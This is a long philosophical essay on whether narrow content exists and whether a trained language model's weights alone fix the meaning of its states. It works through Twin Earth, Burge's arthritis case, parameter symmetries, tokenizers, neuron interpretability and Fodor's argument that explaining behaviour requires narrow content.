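# Narrow content and two-dimensional semantics for trained neural networks

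## The question: can meaning depend only on what is inside a system?

Narrow content is meaning fixed entirely by what is inside a thinker, so an exact duplicate of the thinker would share it regardless of the duplicate's history or surroundings. Philosophers of mind took up the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, after two thought experiments persuaded many of them that ordinary meaning is not narrow, since what a person means by "water" or "arthritis" seems to depend partly on the local chemistry and on how other people use the words. They have disagreed ever since about whether narrow content exists and what it would be. One much-discussed proposal comes from two-dimensional semantics, a family of theories that give a single thought two kinds of meaning. David Chalmers argues that one of these, which he calls "epistemic intension", depends on the thinker alone. The dispute now bears on large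 language models, because engineers can copy the inside of one exactly.

### Content, extension and intension

A state's content is how it represents the world as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature. Its content is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions, and the belief is true if the world is that way. Jackson's *Narrow Content and Representation* puts the same idea in terms of possibilities. A state divides the possibilities into those that fit how it represents things and those that do not, and its content is the set that fits.

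The extension of a term is whatever it picks out, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. The extension of a whole sentence or thought is its truth value. Two terms can share an extension and still differ in meaning, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, illustrated with a stock example. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and the other way round. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out exactly the same animals, but nobody would call the phrases synonyms. An intension captures the difference. It is a function from possible situations to extensions, and in a situation where some animal has a heart and no kidney the two phrases yield different sets. (Putnam himself used the word more loosely, for the concept that goes with a term.)

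An intrinsic property is one that does not depend at all on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penny. Its shape is intrinsic, but being in somebody's pocket is not, since an exact duplicate could be elsewhere. A content is narrow if it could have been different only if the thinker had been different in some intrinsic respect. The encyclopedia's entry *Externalism About Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that "supervenes" on the thinker's intrinsic properties. Any other content is called broad, or wide.

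### Twin Earth

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* sets out two assumptions behind the theories of meaning that Putnam attacked. The first is that knowing what a term means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must pick out the same things with the same word.

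Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth in nearly every respect, down to a double of each inhabitant. The liquid in its rivers and seas tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the locals call it "water", but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same in both places, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

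Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same interior monologue. According to Putnam, their words still differ in extension. Oscar's "water" refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ, although their scientists would need about another fifty years to discover this. Putnam concludes that "meanings" "just ain't in the head", because the two men are the same inside in every relevant way and yet their words refer to different liquids.

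Putnam holds that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, before chemistry could distinguish the two liquids, because of how people introduce such words. Somebody points at a glass and says that this is water. The speaker means whatever is the same liquid as this, and presupposes that the glass holds the stuff other speakers have been calling water. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take any amount of investigation to settle. An English speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, and later chemists could correct the error without changing what the word meant.

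A well-known flaw in the example is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar and his double could not be exact duplicates. Other cases of Putnam's avoid this problem. In one, aluminium and molybdenum have swapped roles and names on Twin Earth, and only a metallurgist could tell an aluminium pan from a molybdenum one. In another, Putnam says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" still refers to elms.

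Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended this argument from words to thoughts. Oscar's double has never seen, drunk or talked about H2O, so it is hard to see how he could believe that water is wet. If the argument succeeds, content depends partly on the natural environment. Not everybody accepts the verdict about 1750. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach objected early on that pointing at a liquid before modern chemistry could not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam just stipulated that it did. Experimental philosophers have tested similar cases and found differing intuitions.

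### The arthritis case

Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) changes only what other people mean by a word, whereas Twin Earth changes the chemistry. Burge begins with a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. The patient also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

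Burge then asks the reader to imagine the same man living the same physical life from birth until he speaks to his doctor. He has the same diseases and pains, and hears the same word forms at the same times. The only difference is that the physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen around him also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, so his use of the word, which was a mistake in the first version, is now correct.

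Burge holds that in this second situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because neither the word "arthritis" in his community nor any other word he has means arthritis. His statement to his doctor expresses a different belief, which may well be true. His body, experience and dispositions are the same in both situations, but the contents of his thoughts differ.

If Burge is right, content depends partly on the linguistic community. His argument applies much more widely than Putnam's because it requires only a thinker who partly understands a word and defers to others about the rest of its meaning, with no hidden difference in chemistry. Burge thought the argument would work as well with a colour adjective, an action verb or a term for an artefact.

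Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reply that the patient never had his community's concept. Because he thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh, he has a concept of his own, perhaps "tharthritis", and he has it in both versions of the story. Bach took the patient's odd inferences as evidence for this. Crane's *All The Difference in the World* (1991) added, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that the man has the same dispositions to behave in both situations and therefore the same contents. Burge conceded that a person who incompletely understands a notion also has another content that roughly captures his understanding, and his critics ask why the communal content is then needed. But the patient's reaction to his doctor supports Burge. If he had meant tharthritis all along, his belief would have been true and he would have had no reason to withdraw it.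 He withdraws it at once, which suggests that he was trying to talk about whatever everyone else calls arthritis.

### Three responses

Extreme externalists, such as Burge and Robert Stalnaker in *Context and Content* (1999), accept both cases and conclude that all or nearly all content is broad. Stalnaker agrees that the way the world is according to a thinker can differ from what the words in a report of his belief ordinarily express, but he does not think that this makes the former narrow. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that belief states are no less "causally and socially infected" than the language people use to report them.

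Extreme internalists, including Segal, Crane and Bach, hold that the thought experiments fail and that ordinary content is already narrow. In *A slim book about narrow content*, Segal (2000) claims that the "cognitive content" of psychological states supervenes on microstructure. One of his arguments starts from concepts that refer to nothing. Chemists once reasoned with the concept of phlogiston, and the concept helps explain what they did, even though no phlogiston existed to contribute to its content. Segal suspects that concepts of kinds that do exist also guide reasoning and action without the kind contributing to their content.

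Moderate internalists accept that ordinary content is often broad, but think many states also have narrow content. Oscar and his double would then share their narrow content but differ in their broad content. Most of the writing in favour of narrow content comes from moderates, because they have to explain what this additional content is.

Externalism is the more popular view. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* shows that about 26% accept or lean towards internalism about mental content. However, the question named only internalism and externalism, and someone with a moderate view could reasonably have chosen either.

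More recently, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have argued that no kind of thought content is both narrow and theoretically significant. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, replies that many of their arguments rely on indexical thoughts (those involving "I" or "now") and so don't address the view they are meant to refute. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the demand for significance seems right. Duplicates share many properties, such as mass, and a narrow content is of interest only if it serves some of the purposes for which people wanted content.

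### Frege's puzzle

Extension cannot do some of that work, as the case of Venus shows. "Hesperus" names the evening star and "Phosphorus" names the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Anyone can tell that Hesperus is Hesperus without looking at the sky, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A rational person who had not heard of the discovery could believe that Hesperus is a planet while denying that Phosphorus is one. If meaning were only extension, the two identity statements would mean the same, because the names have the same extension. The German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that a name also has a sense, a way of presenting the thing it picks out. Twin Earth involves matching thinkers whose words have different extensions, whereas the Venus puzzle involves one thinker who represents a single extension in two ways. Many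 defenders of narrow content hope that one notion will account for both cases.

### How a language model works

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed list. The program looks up a row of numbers for each token in the text and passes these rows through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, and mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so the row for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The program computes the probabilities from the last token's row after the final layer. A good model assigns "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". The program then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

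The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply by. A large model has billions of them or more, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input, and they change with each one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, matches this division to one in human psychology. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the counterpart of such a standing belief would be in the weights, and the counterpart of a judgement that someone is making now would be in the activations.

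The weights start as random numbers and are set by training. Engineers run the network on an enormous amount of text and shift each weight slightly in the direction that makes the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further on feedback. People or automatic checkers score its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chalmers notes that this stage typically rewards true answers, though imperfectly.

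At deployment, the developer usually freezes the weights and copies them to many machines, where they serve different people at the same time. One copy may have a search engine or a camera attached, while another with the same weights receives only typed text.

### The question for trained networks

Much of the debate over whether language models mean anything concerns their history and surroundings. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) retells a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns a language only by eavesdropping and never grasps what the words mean, because it has no access to the things they refer to. Some replies are equally externalist. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the training text has a history of meaningful use in a community, so a model can use its words with the meanings they have there. Against this, *The Outputs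 of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) invokes Saul Kripke's view that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to others. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's proposal that an internal state refers only if it stands in the right causal and informational relations to the world and has a selection history that gave it the function of carrying that information. If any of these views is right, a complete list of a network's weights would not determine what its states refer to.

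According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", stringing words together without meaning, works only on an externalist theory of meaning. On an internalist theory, where a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, a model's words could have meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* likewise allows that a model's representations can carry something like Frege's sense.

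Chalmers thinks the question matters in practice. Researchers would like to work out what a network represents and what its goals are by studying its internals, but if externalism is true, they will also need to know about its environment. One option is to settle for narrow content. Chalmers suggests that, for many purposes, a description such as "the clear liquid around here" could replace "water" with little loss.

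Suppose engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth train networks of the same design. The training texts match character for character, since the doubles wrote the same sentences, and every step of training matches, so the two networks end up with identical weights. (A duplicate of a model needs a more careful definition than this.) Under the same conditions, the same prompt about water produces the same activations and the same reply in both. But one network was trained on text that people wrote about H2O, and the other on text about XYZ. An arthritis version is harder to construct, because a model's training text contains far more of its community's usage than Burge's patient heard, and a difference in usage would normally leave a difference in the weights. The case would need a word whose disputed uses happened to be missing from the text.

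If Putnam's verdict carries over to networks, "water" has one extension in the first network and another in the second. The open question is whether, if two models share all their weights but differ in history or surroundings, their states must also share some meaning. The identical weights don't answer this, because the question assumes them. The states would have to share content, a way of representing the world that could be right or wrong, and the weights would have to determine that content regardless of where each network came from or where it runs.

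## What counts as an exact duplicate of a trained model

A content is narrow only if every exact duplicate of the thinker would share it, so the idea is only as clear as the idea of a duplicate. With people, philosophers usually imagine copying the whole body. With a language model, it is less obvious what to copy. A developer releases a file of weights, a program runs it, and the system that answers a user may also include a transcript, a store of notes and a search engine. The more a system includes, the more easily its contents count as narrow. If the whole web counted as part of the model, almost any content could be narrow, and internalism would be trivially true.

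### Where the system ends

One very small network takes a number, x, and outputs 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, 1 − x). Each term comes from a hidden unit, a simple artificial neuron that multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant (its bias) and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The first unit has an input weight of 1 and a bias of 0, and the second has an input weight of −1 and a bias of 1. The network multiplies their results by output weights of 2 and 3, respectively, and adds them. At x = 2, it outputs 4.

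Suppose someone copies only the six numbers in this network's weight file, and a different program reads them but leaves out the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 2, that program would output 2·2 + 3·(−1) = 1. So a weight file alone does not determine what a network computes, and it would be strange if it determined what the network's states mean.

An exact duplicate of a trained model has the same weights, the same architecture (the plan of layers and operations) and the same code that carries it out. Together these contain whatever the network learned in training, including the counterparts of standing beliefs. They don't include the training text, the users or their prompts. People who ask whether the weights alone fix a model's meanings are tacitly holding the architecture and code constant, which is the sensible way to take the question.

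Besides its weights and code, a model in a running conversation has the text so far and the activations that text has produced. Suppose two copies of a model are talking to different users, and only one user has mentioned a nut allergy. The copies have the same weights and code but different activations. So the weights alone can't fix the content of a judgement one copy is now making about its user's allergy. At most, the weights and the received text fix it together. This is only a small problem for the internalist, since a person's current thoughts also depend on what they have just heard. The words of the prompt are part of the system once it has processed them, though the person who typed them is not.

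Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to something of roughly this size. In his view it is a virtual entity that belongs to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware. The entity persists even if a company computes one reply on one machine and the next reply on another.

An agent is a larger system still. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and persists between sessions without any change to the weights. At each call to the model, a program inserts a document that sets out Ada's values and voice, and retrieves relevant notes from earlier sessions. With another document, the same weights would presumably produce another character. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes information that an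 agent has in storage from information that is active. An instruction about privacy in the memory store has no effect on the next action unless the program has retrieved it into the model's context. One could therefore count a note as part of the thinker only while it is in the context. Someone who thinks the agent's standing beliefs include its notes would count the whole store. Tools such as a search engine are harder to count as part of the thinker, because their results change with the world, and a system that included them would contain part of its own environment.

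### Tokenizers, rounding and noise

A separate program called the tokenizer cuts the input text into tokens and looks up each token's number. The network receives only these numbers and produces new ones, which the tokenizer turns back into text. The numbering is arbitrary, since an engineer could renumber the whole vocabulary, reorder the matching rows of weights, and leave every conversation unchanged.

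Changing the tokenizer while leaving the weights alone is more troublesome. Suppose an engineer swaps the entries for "cat" and "dog". When a user asks how to spell "dog", the network now receives the number that used to stand for "cat". It learned in training which letters go with that number, so it replies "c-a-t". It likewise answers yes if the user asks whether a dog purrs.

If the tokenizer is internal, the system with the swapped tokenizer is not a duplicate of the original, and its contents may differ. If the tokenizer is external, the two systems are duplicates, and the network represents what it did before. The swap would only garble its communication with users, as a dishonest interpreter could do to a person. The second description seems better when the question is what the weights fix, because the tokenizer's list is not among the weights and the network never receives it as input.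 On that description, however, the content that "cat" has three letters would not be narrow, although models can often spell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that narrowness can be treated as relative to a range of possibilities, which would soften this result. Contents about spelling would then be narrow relative to deployments that use the original tokenizer, since every duplicate among them shares those contents, but not relative to all possible deployments.

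Rounding raises a different problem. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and to save memory people run copies in which they have rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. A rounded copy may give nearly the same answers, but it is not an exact duplicate, so the definition of narrow content does not require it to share any content with the original. A theory on which rounding one weight from 0.50012 to 0.5 changed the meaning of every state would still be a theory of narrow content, though hardly a useful one. It is natural to allow some tolerance. However, a long series of roundings, each too small to matter, can end in a network that outputs gibberish. Either content changes at some particular step or sameness of content comes in degrees. (Models that are similar without being copies raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

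Even with identical weights, two runs on the same prompt can differ slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Companies process users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and the replies then diverge.

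Other people's requests are part of the environment, and they affect content only by changing the activations, as street noise changes what a passer-by is thinking. Externalists make a stronger claim, that content could differ even if all the activations were the same. Variation between runs is no evidence for this claim. It does mean that two runs of one model on one prompt may not be exact duplicates, even though their weights and code are identical.

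### Different weights, same outputs

The small network's weights can also change without changing what it computes. At x = 0.5 each hidden unit produces 0.5, so the output is 2·0.5 + 3·0.5 = 2.5. Swapping the two units, so that the one with output weight 3 comes first in the file, only changes the order of the sum from 1 + 1.5 to 1.5 + 1. We can also double the input weight of the unit that computes max(0, x) and halve its output weight. The network then computes 1·max(0, 2x) + 3·max(0, 1 − x), which at x = 0.5 is again 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The output stays the same at every x because max(0, 2x) is always twice max(0, x). Rescaling the other unit this way would also require doubling its bias.

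*Flat oceans* (2026) gives the standard definition of a parameter symmetry as a reversible change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input, whatever the starting weights. Any positive number could replace the 2 in the example, so infinitely many weight files compute the same function.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, have many such symmetries. Each layer has a feed-forward part made of hidden units like those above, but with thousands of inputs and outputs. Reordering these units never changes the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that rescaling them also leaves the output unchanged if they replace negative numbers with zero, but not if they use the smoother formula GELU.

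Each layer also has attention heads, which mix in numbers from earlier tokens. A head computes a "query" from the current token's row of numbers, and a "key" and a "value" from each row so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head adds. If an engineer doubles all the queries and halves all the keys, every match stays the same. More generally, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the matrices, a head's weights affect the output only through two products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices. Any change that preserves both products therefore leaves the output the same. Swapping whole heads also leaves it the same, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes.

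Some design details limit these freedoms. In many recent models, several heads share their keys, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that this reduces the freedom to rotate queries and keys from one rotation per head to one per group of heads. One can also rotate the residual stream, the running row of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, if one changes the weights to compensate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) leaves such symmetries out of its main evidence because the steps that normalise the row can make them only approximate. It counts the attention symmetries as exact in real arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

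There is a good reason to require content to survive these changes, even though the definition in terms of exact duplicates doesn't obviously do so, since the weights differ. If doubling one weight and halving another changed the meaning of a state, that change in meaning would make no difference to what the network did on any input. Such content could not explain the model's behaviour or help anyone predict it. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) recommends treating all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point during training. A theory of content can do the same, but it would then have to attach content to what the symmetries preserve, such as the two products in an attention head, and not to individual weights.

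Matching outputs alone do not make two networks exact duplicates. Suppose the small network only ever receives inputs between 0 and 1. In that range its output is 3 − x, and a network with a single hidden unit, max(0, 3 − x), gives the same answers. No reordering or rescaling turns two units into one. The two networks compute the same output differently, and an internalist can reasonably hold that their states differ in content. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes a related case, in which a unit gives zero on every permitted input, so changing its output weights has no effect. This depends on which inputs are permitted. For a language model, they should be all the token sequences that fit in its context window, because limiting them to the prompts people happen to send would make duplication depend on the environment again.

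### Which internal item has the content?

Even after we settle the boundary of the system, it is unclear what inside it has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the question to being asked how much "that thing over there" weighs, when the thing might be a dog, its front leg or its fur. In a network, the content might belong to a neuron, a direction, a learned feature or the whole state.

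A neuron here is a hidden unit of the feed-forward part. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that an active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers long doubted that single neurons meant much. Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

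In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata takes a much more favourable view of neurons and attributes the old examples mostly to faulty architectures and weak tools. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata admits that these figures depend on the chosen thresholds and on what counts as one job. Some apparent mixtures are explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

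Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, as against random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

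The symmetries give another reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units. Reordering and rescaling leave each neuron recognisable, because the network applies its activation function to every neuron separately. By contrast, an engineer can mix the numbers inside a query with one another without changing the output. The sign of a neuron's activation may not be fixed either. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities, and one can usually flip the sign of one quantity and of the output weights together without changing the output. Such a neuron's positive and negative activations may differ in content, but it can't matter which of the two is labelled positive.

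A neuron can be described by what activates it or by what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the same contribution in response to unrelated triggers. It makes the word "John" more likely both when a prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. When they judged neurons by their contributions, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these tend to represent related concepts. So a neuron might have something like the content of a word, which is neither true nor false, but a belief that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of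 France, is probably spread over many neurons.

The second candidate is a direction, meaning fixed proportions among the numbers in a row of activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other directions each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. A direction therefore doesn't always have a single effect that grows with its strength. Hewitt found these directions by optimisation, so the network might never enter such states on its own. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave more simply.

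Learned features are patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's activations. The case for calling them intrinsic is weaker, because the list of features depends partly on the data and settings researchers choose for the autoencoder. They may also be less necessary than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with these features. But neurons are only part of a network, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. If that is right, some contents there will belong to patterns that no single neuron matches.

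Treating the network's whole state as the bearer of content is the safest choice, because the complete set of activations has whatever content the network has. It is also the least informative, because it doesn't let us distinguish a judgement about Paris from a judgement about the user's allergy. The most plausible view is probably a mixed one, in which neurons bear concept-like content and larger patterns bear whole thoughts.

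None of the neuron studies shows that the content is narrow, because researchers describe neurons in ordinary words, which have broad meanings. If researchers on Twin Earth examined a network with the same weights, they would label the corresponding neuron "water" but mean XYZ by it.

### A definition for token thoughts

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, the critics of narrow content from the previous section, define narrowness for token thoughts, meaning particular states that occur in a particular thinker at a time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, start with a content assignment, which gives every possible thought a content. A content determines a function from indices to truth values, where an index is a possible world, perhaps together with a time and an agent. Each thought also has a "qualitative agential profile", which covers what the thought is like intrinsically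 and how it relates to everything else in the agent's inner life. The assignment C is narrow if, for all possible thoughts α and β:

if profile(α) = profile(β), then C(α) = C(β).

"Qualitative" excludes facts about particular things. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, give the example that being square is a qualitative property, but being Yasmine's neural firing number 347 is not. They think that internalists could let such particulars count too. The qualitative version is the relevant one for trained networks, since two copies on two machines are different particulars and the question is what they must share.

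This definition is stricter than the older one, which compares only whole agents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne imagine two duplicate brains, each with one belief in a red hemisphere and one in a blue hemisphere. In one brain, the red belief has the content p and the blue belief has the content q. In the other, the contents are reversed because a baboon is nearby. Both brains believe p and q, so comparing whole agents reveals no difference, even though the environment affects which belief has which content. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, replies that the older definition can also reveal this difference. If the blue hemisphere were removed from both brains, one should be left believing p and the other q. Byrne also doubts that thoughts are items located inside agents. That doubt has less force for networks, because researchers can point to the same neuron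 in two copies, though that neuron may not be a thought.

The definition alone is easy to satisfy. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out that an assignment that gives every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4 is narrow, so they ask whether any narrow assignment meets further conditions, mainly that a thought's content should yield the truth value the thought has at its own index. Bourget and Mendelovici object that this misses what internalists care about, which is whether the thought represents the content assigned to it. Their objection matters for interpretability research because a program that maps activations to sentences can be narrow, always giving identical activations identical sentences, while the network may not represent the content of any of those sentences.

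The definition distinguishes two changes to the small network that leave its output the same. Swapping the hidden units seems to preserve each unit's profile, provided that its place in the file is only a label. There is still a unit with input weight 1 and output weight 2, and its relations to the rest are the same. Rescaling that unit, which doubles its input weight, does change its profile. So a narrow assignment must give each unit the same content before and after the swap, but it must ignore the rescaling only if we add the further argument about idle differences.

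The profile also covers what happens inside the agent throughout its history. If a model's history includes its training, two networks that reached the same weights by different routes have different profiles, and the definition allows their contents to differ. If the history starts when training ends, the two networks must share their narrow contents when given the same inputs. Only the second reading fits the question of what the weights alone can determine. The networks on Earth and Twin Earth count as duplicates on either reading, because every step of their training matched.

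## The argument that explaining behaviour requires narrow content

Defining narrow content does not show that anyone needs it. The best-known argument that psychology does comes from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Suppose Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are both thirsty and both walk to the tap. Their bodies make the same movements, apparently for the same reasons, although one man wants H2O and the other wants XYZ. Fodor thought that a scientific psychology should put the two men's mental states in the same category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his argument into three premises:

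1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers, meaning its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic, because duplicates can differ in it.

If the second and third premises are true, broad content can't give a mental state its power over behaviour. But if the first premise is also true, some content does, so there must be narrow content.

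The first premise is close to common sense, since Oscar goes to the tap because of what he wants and what he believes about taps. The third follows from the Twin Earth case. Most of the dispute is about the second, which has two arguments for it. One is that causation is local. The liquid in Twin Earth's lakes can affect what Oscar's double does only by affecting his body, and his body matches Oscar's. The other is that we compare causal powers in the same contexts. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger, since we would have to compare what each could lift in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets H2O from his tap and his double gets XYZ, but either would get whatever the local tap supplied.

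Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, recounts an analogy of Fodor's. Every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain dime of Fodor's lies heads up, and as a T-particle while it lies tails up. Fodor can convert all the particles at once by turning the dime over, but none of them behaves any differently as a result. He thought it would be mad to sort particles this way in physics, and that sorting the twins' thoughts by the liquid in each twin's environment would be the same mistake in psychology.

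### Classifying causes by their surroundings

Burge agrees that causation is local, but he denies that this determines how a science should classify causes. Egan supports him by pointing out that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins, which doesn't imply that a rock's origins act on it from a distance. Similarly, if an animal exactly like a pterodactyl evolved tomorrow, biologists would count it as a new species because of its ancestry. Egan thinks the real trouble with H-particles is that distinguishing them from other particles explains nothing new. If so, we have to look at psychology, rather than a general principle about causes, to find out whether broad content explains anything.

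An externalist might also object that the twins do not behave alike, because one asks for water and the other asks for XYZ. Egan responds with an example of two physically identical answering machines. One was designed for single people and plays the message "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View". The messages are different even though they sound the same. Fodor therefore can't infer from the twins' matching brains that their behaviour is of the same type. The externalist can't infer from a difference in behaviour that the twins' mental states differ, either, because their surroundings may account for the whole difference in behaviour.

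Burge's other general reply is that we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. For example, a heart differs from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could swap them. The organs do seem to differ in what they are for, but a surgeon planning the swap would want to know what each would do in the other body, and for that purpose they have the same powers. So the example doesn't settle which comparison a psychologist should make.

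### Marr's theory of vision

Burge's most detailed reply concerns David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of things from flat images on the retina. The images alone don't settle the shapes, so the system relies on assumptions that usually hold in our world. One is that if a set of moving points could belong to a rigid body, it does. Shimon Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points in a rigid body determine their arrangement in space, provided the points don't all lie in one plane.

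According to Burge, Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by what normally causes them. If different objects, or different laws of optics, regularly produced the same patterns in a person's eyes and brain, the person's visual states would represent different things, even though nothing inside the person had changed. Burge concludes that the theory uses broad content. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he describes this as a framework that perceptual psychology had assumed without spelling it out.

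Segal thinks that the theory gives visual states narrow contents, which would stay the same in Burge's imagined world, rather than classifying the states by their normal causes. Egan doubts that such contents could explain anything. Each would have to be a long list of alternatives, one for every possible normal cause, and it is hard to see what this would add to a plain description of the pattern in the image.

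Egan's own answer is that content isn't part of the theory itself. Marr set out to describe a mechanism, and if someone with that mechanism moved to Burge's other world, the theory would still be true of her, because her visual system would compute the same functions by the same steps. Egan thinks Marr described these functions in terms of surfaces and shapes to make them easier to understand and to show how they help people get about in a world like ours.

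This defends the view that psychology can ignore the environment, but it gives Fodor little support, because if a theory of the mechanism needs no content, it doesn't need narrow content. *Content Computation and Externalism* reports that most philosophers agree with Egan that computational theories refer essentially only to the syntax (formal structure) of representations.

### Fodor's second attempt

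Fodor came to accept that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect causal powers. Being a planet is relational because two chunks of rock could match molecule for molecule while only one was a planet, because only one orbited a star. In *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991), he therefore needed a test for whether a relational property affects causal powers, which being a planet would pass and having a broad content would fail.

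Baker (1994) sets out the test in *Content and Context*. Suppose two causes differ in some property, and their effects differ as a result. The difference between the causes is a difference in causal power only if its connection to the difference in effects is not a conceptual truth, one that holds just because of the concepts involved. Thoughts about water lead to drilling for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead to drilling for XYZ. But drilling counts as drilling for water because of the thought behind it, so the connection is conceptual and broad content fails the test. By contrast, if thinking about topology gave people headaches, that connection could have been otherwise.

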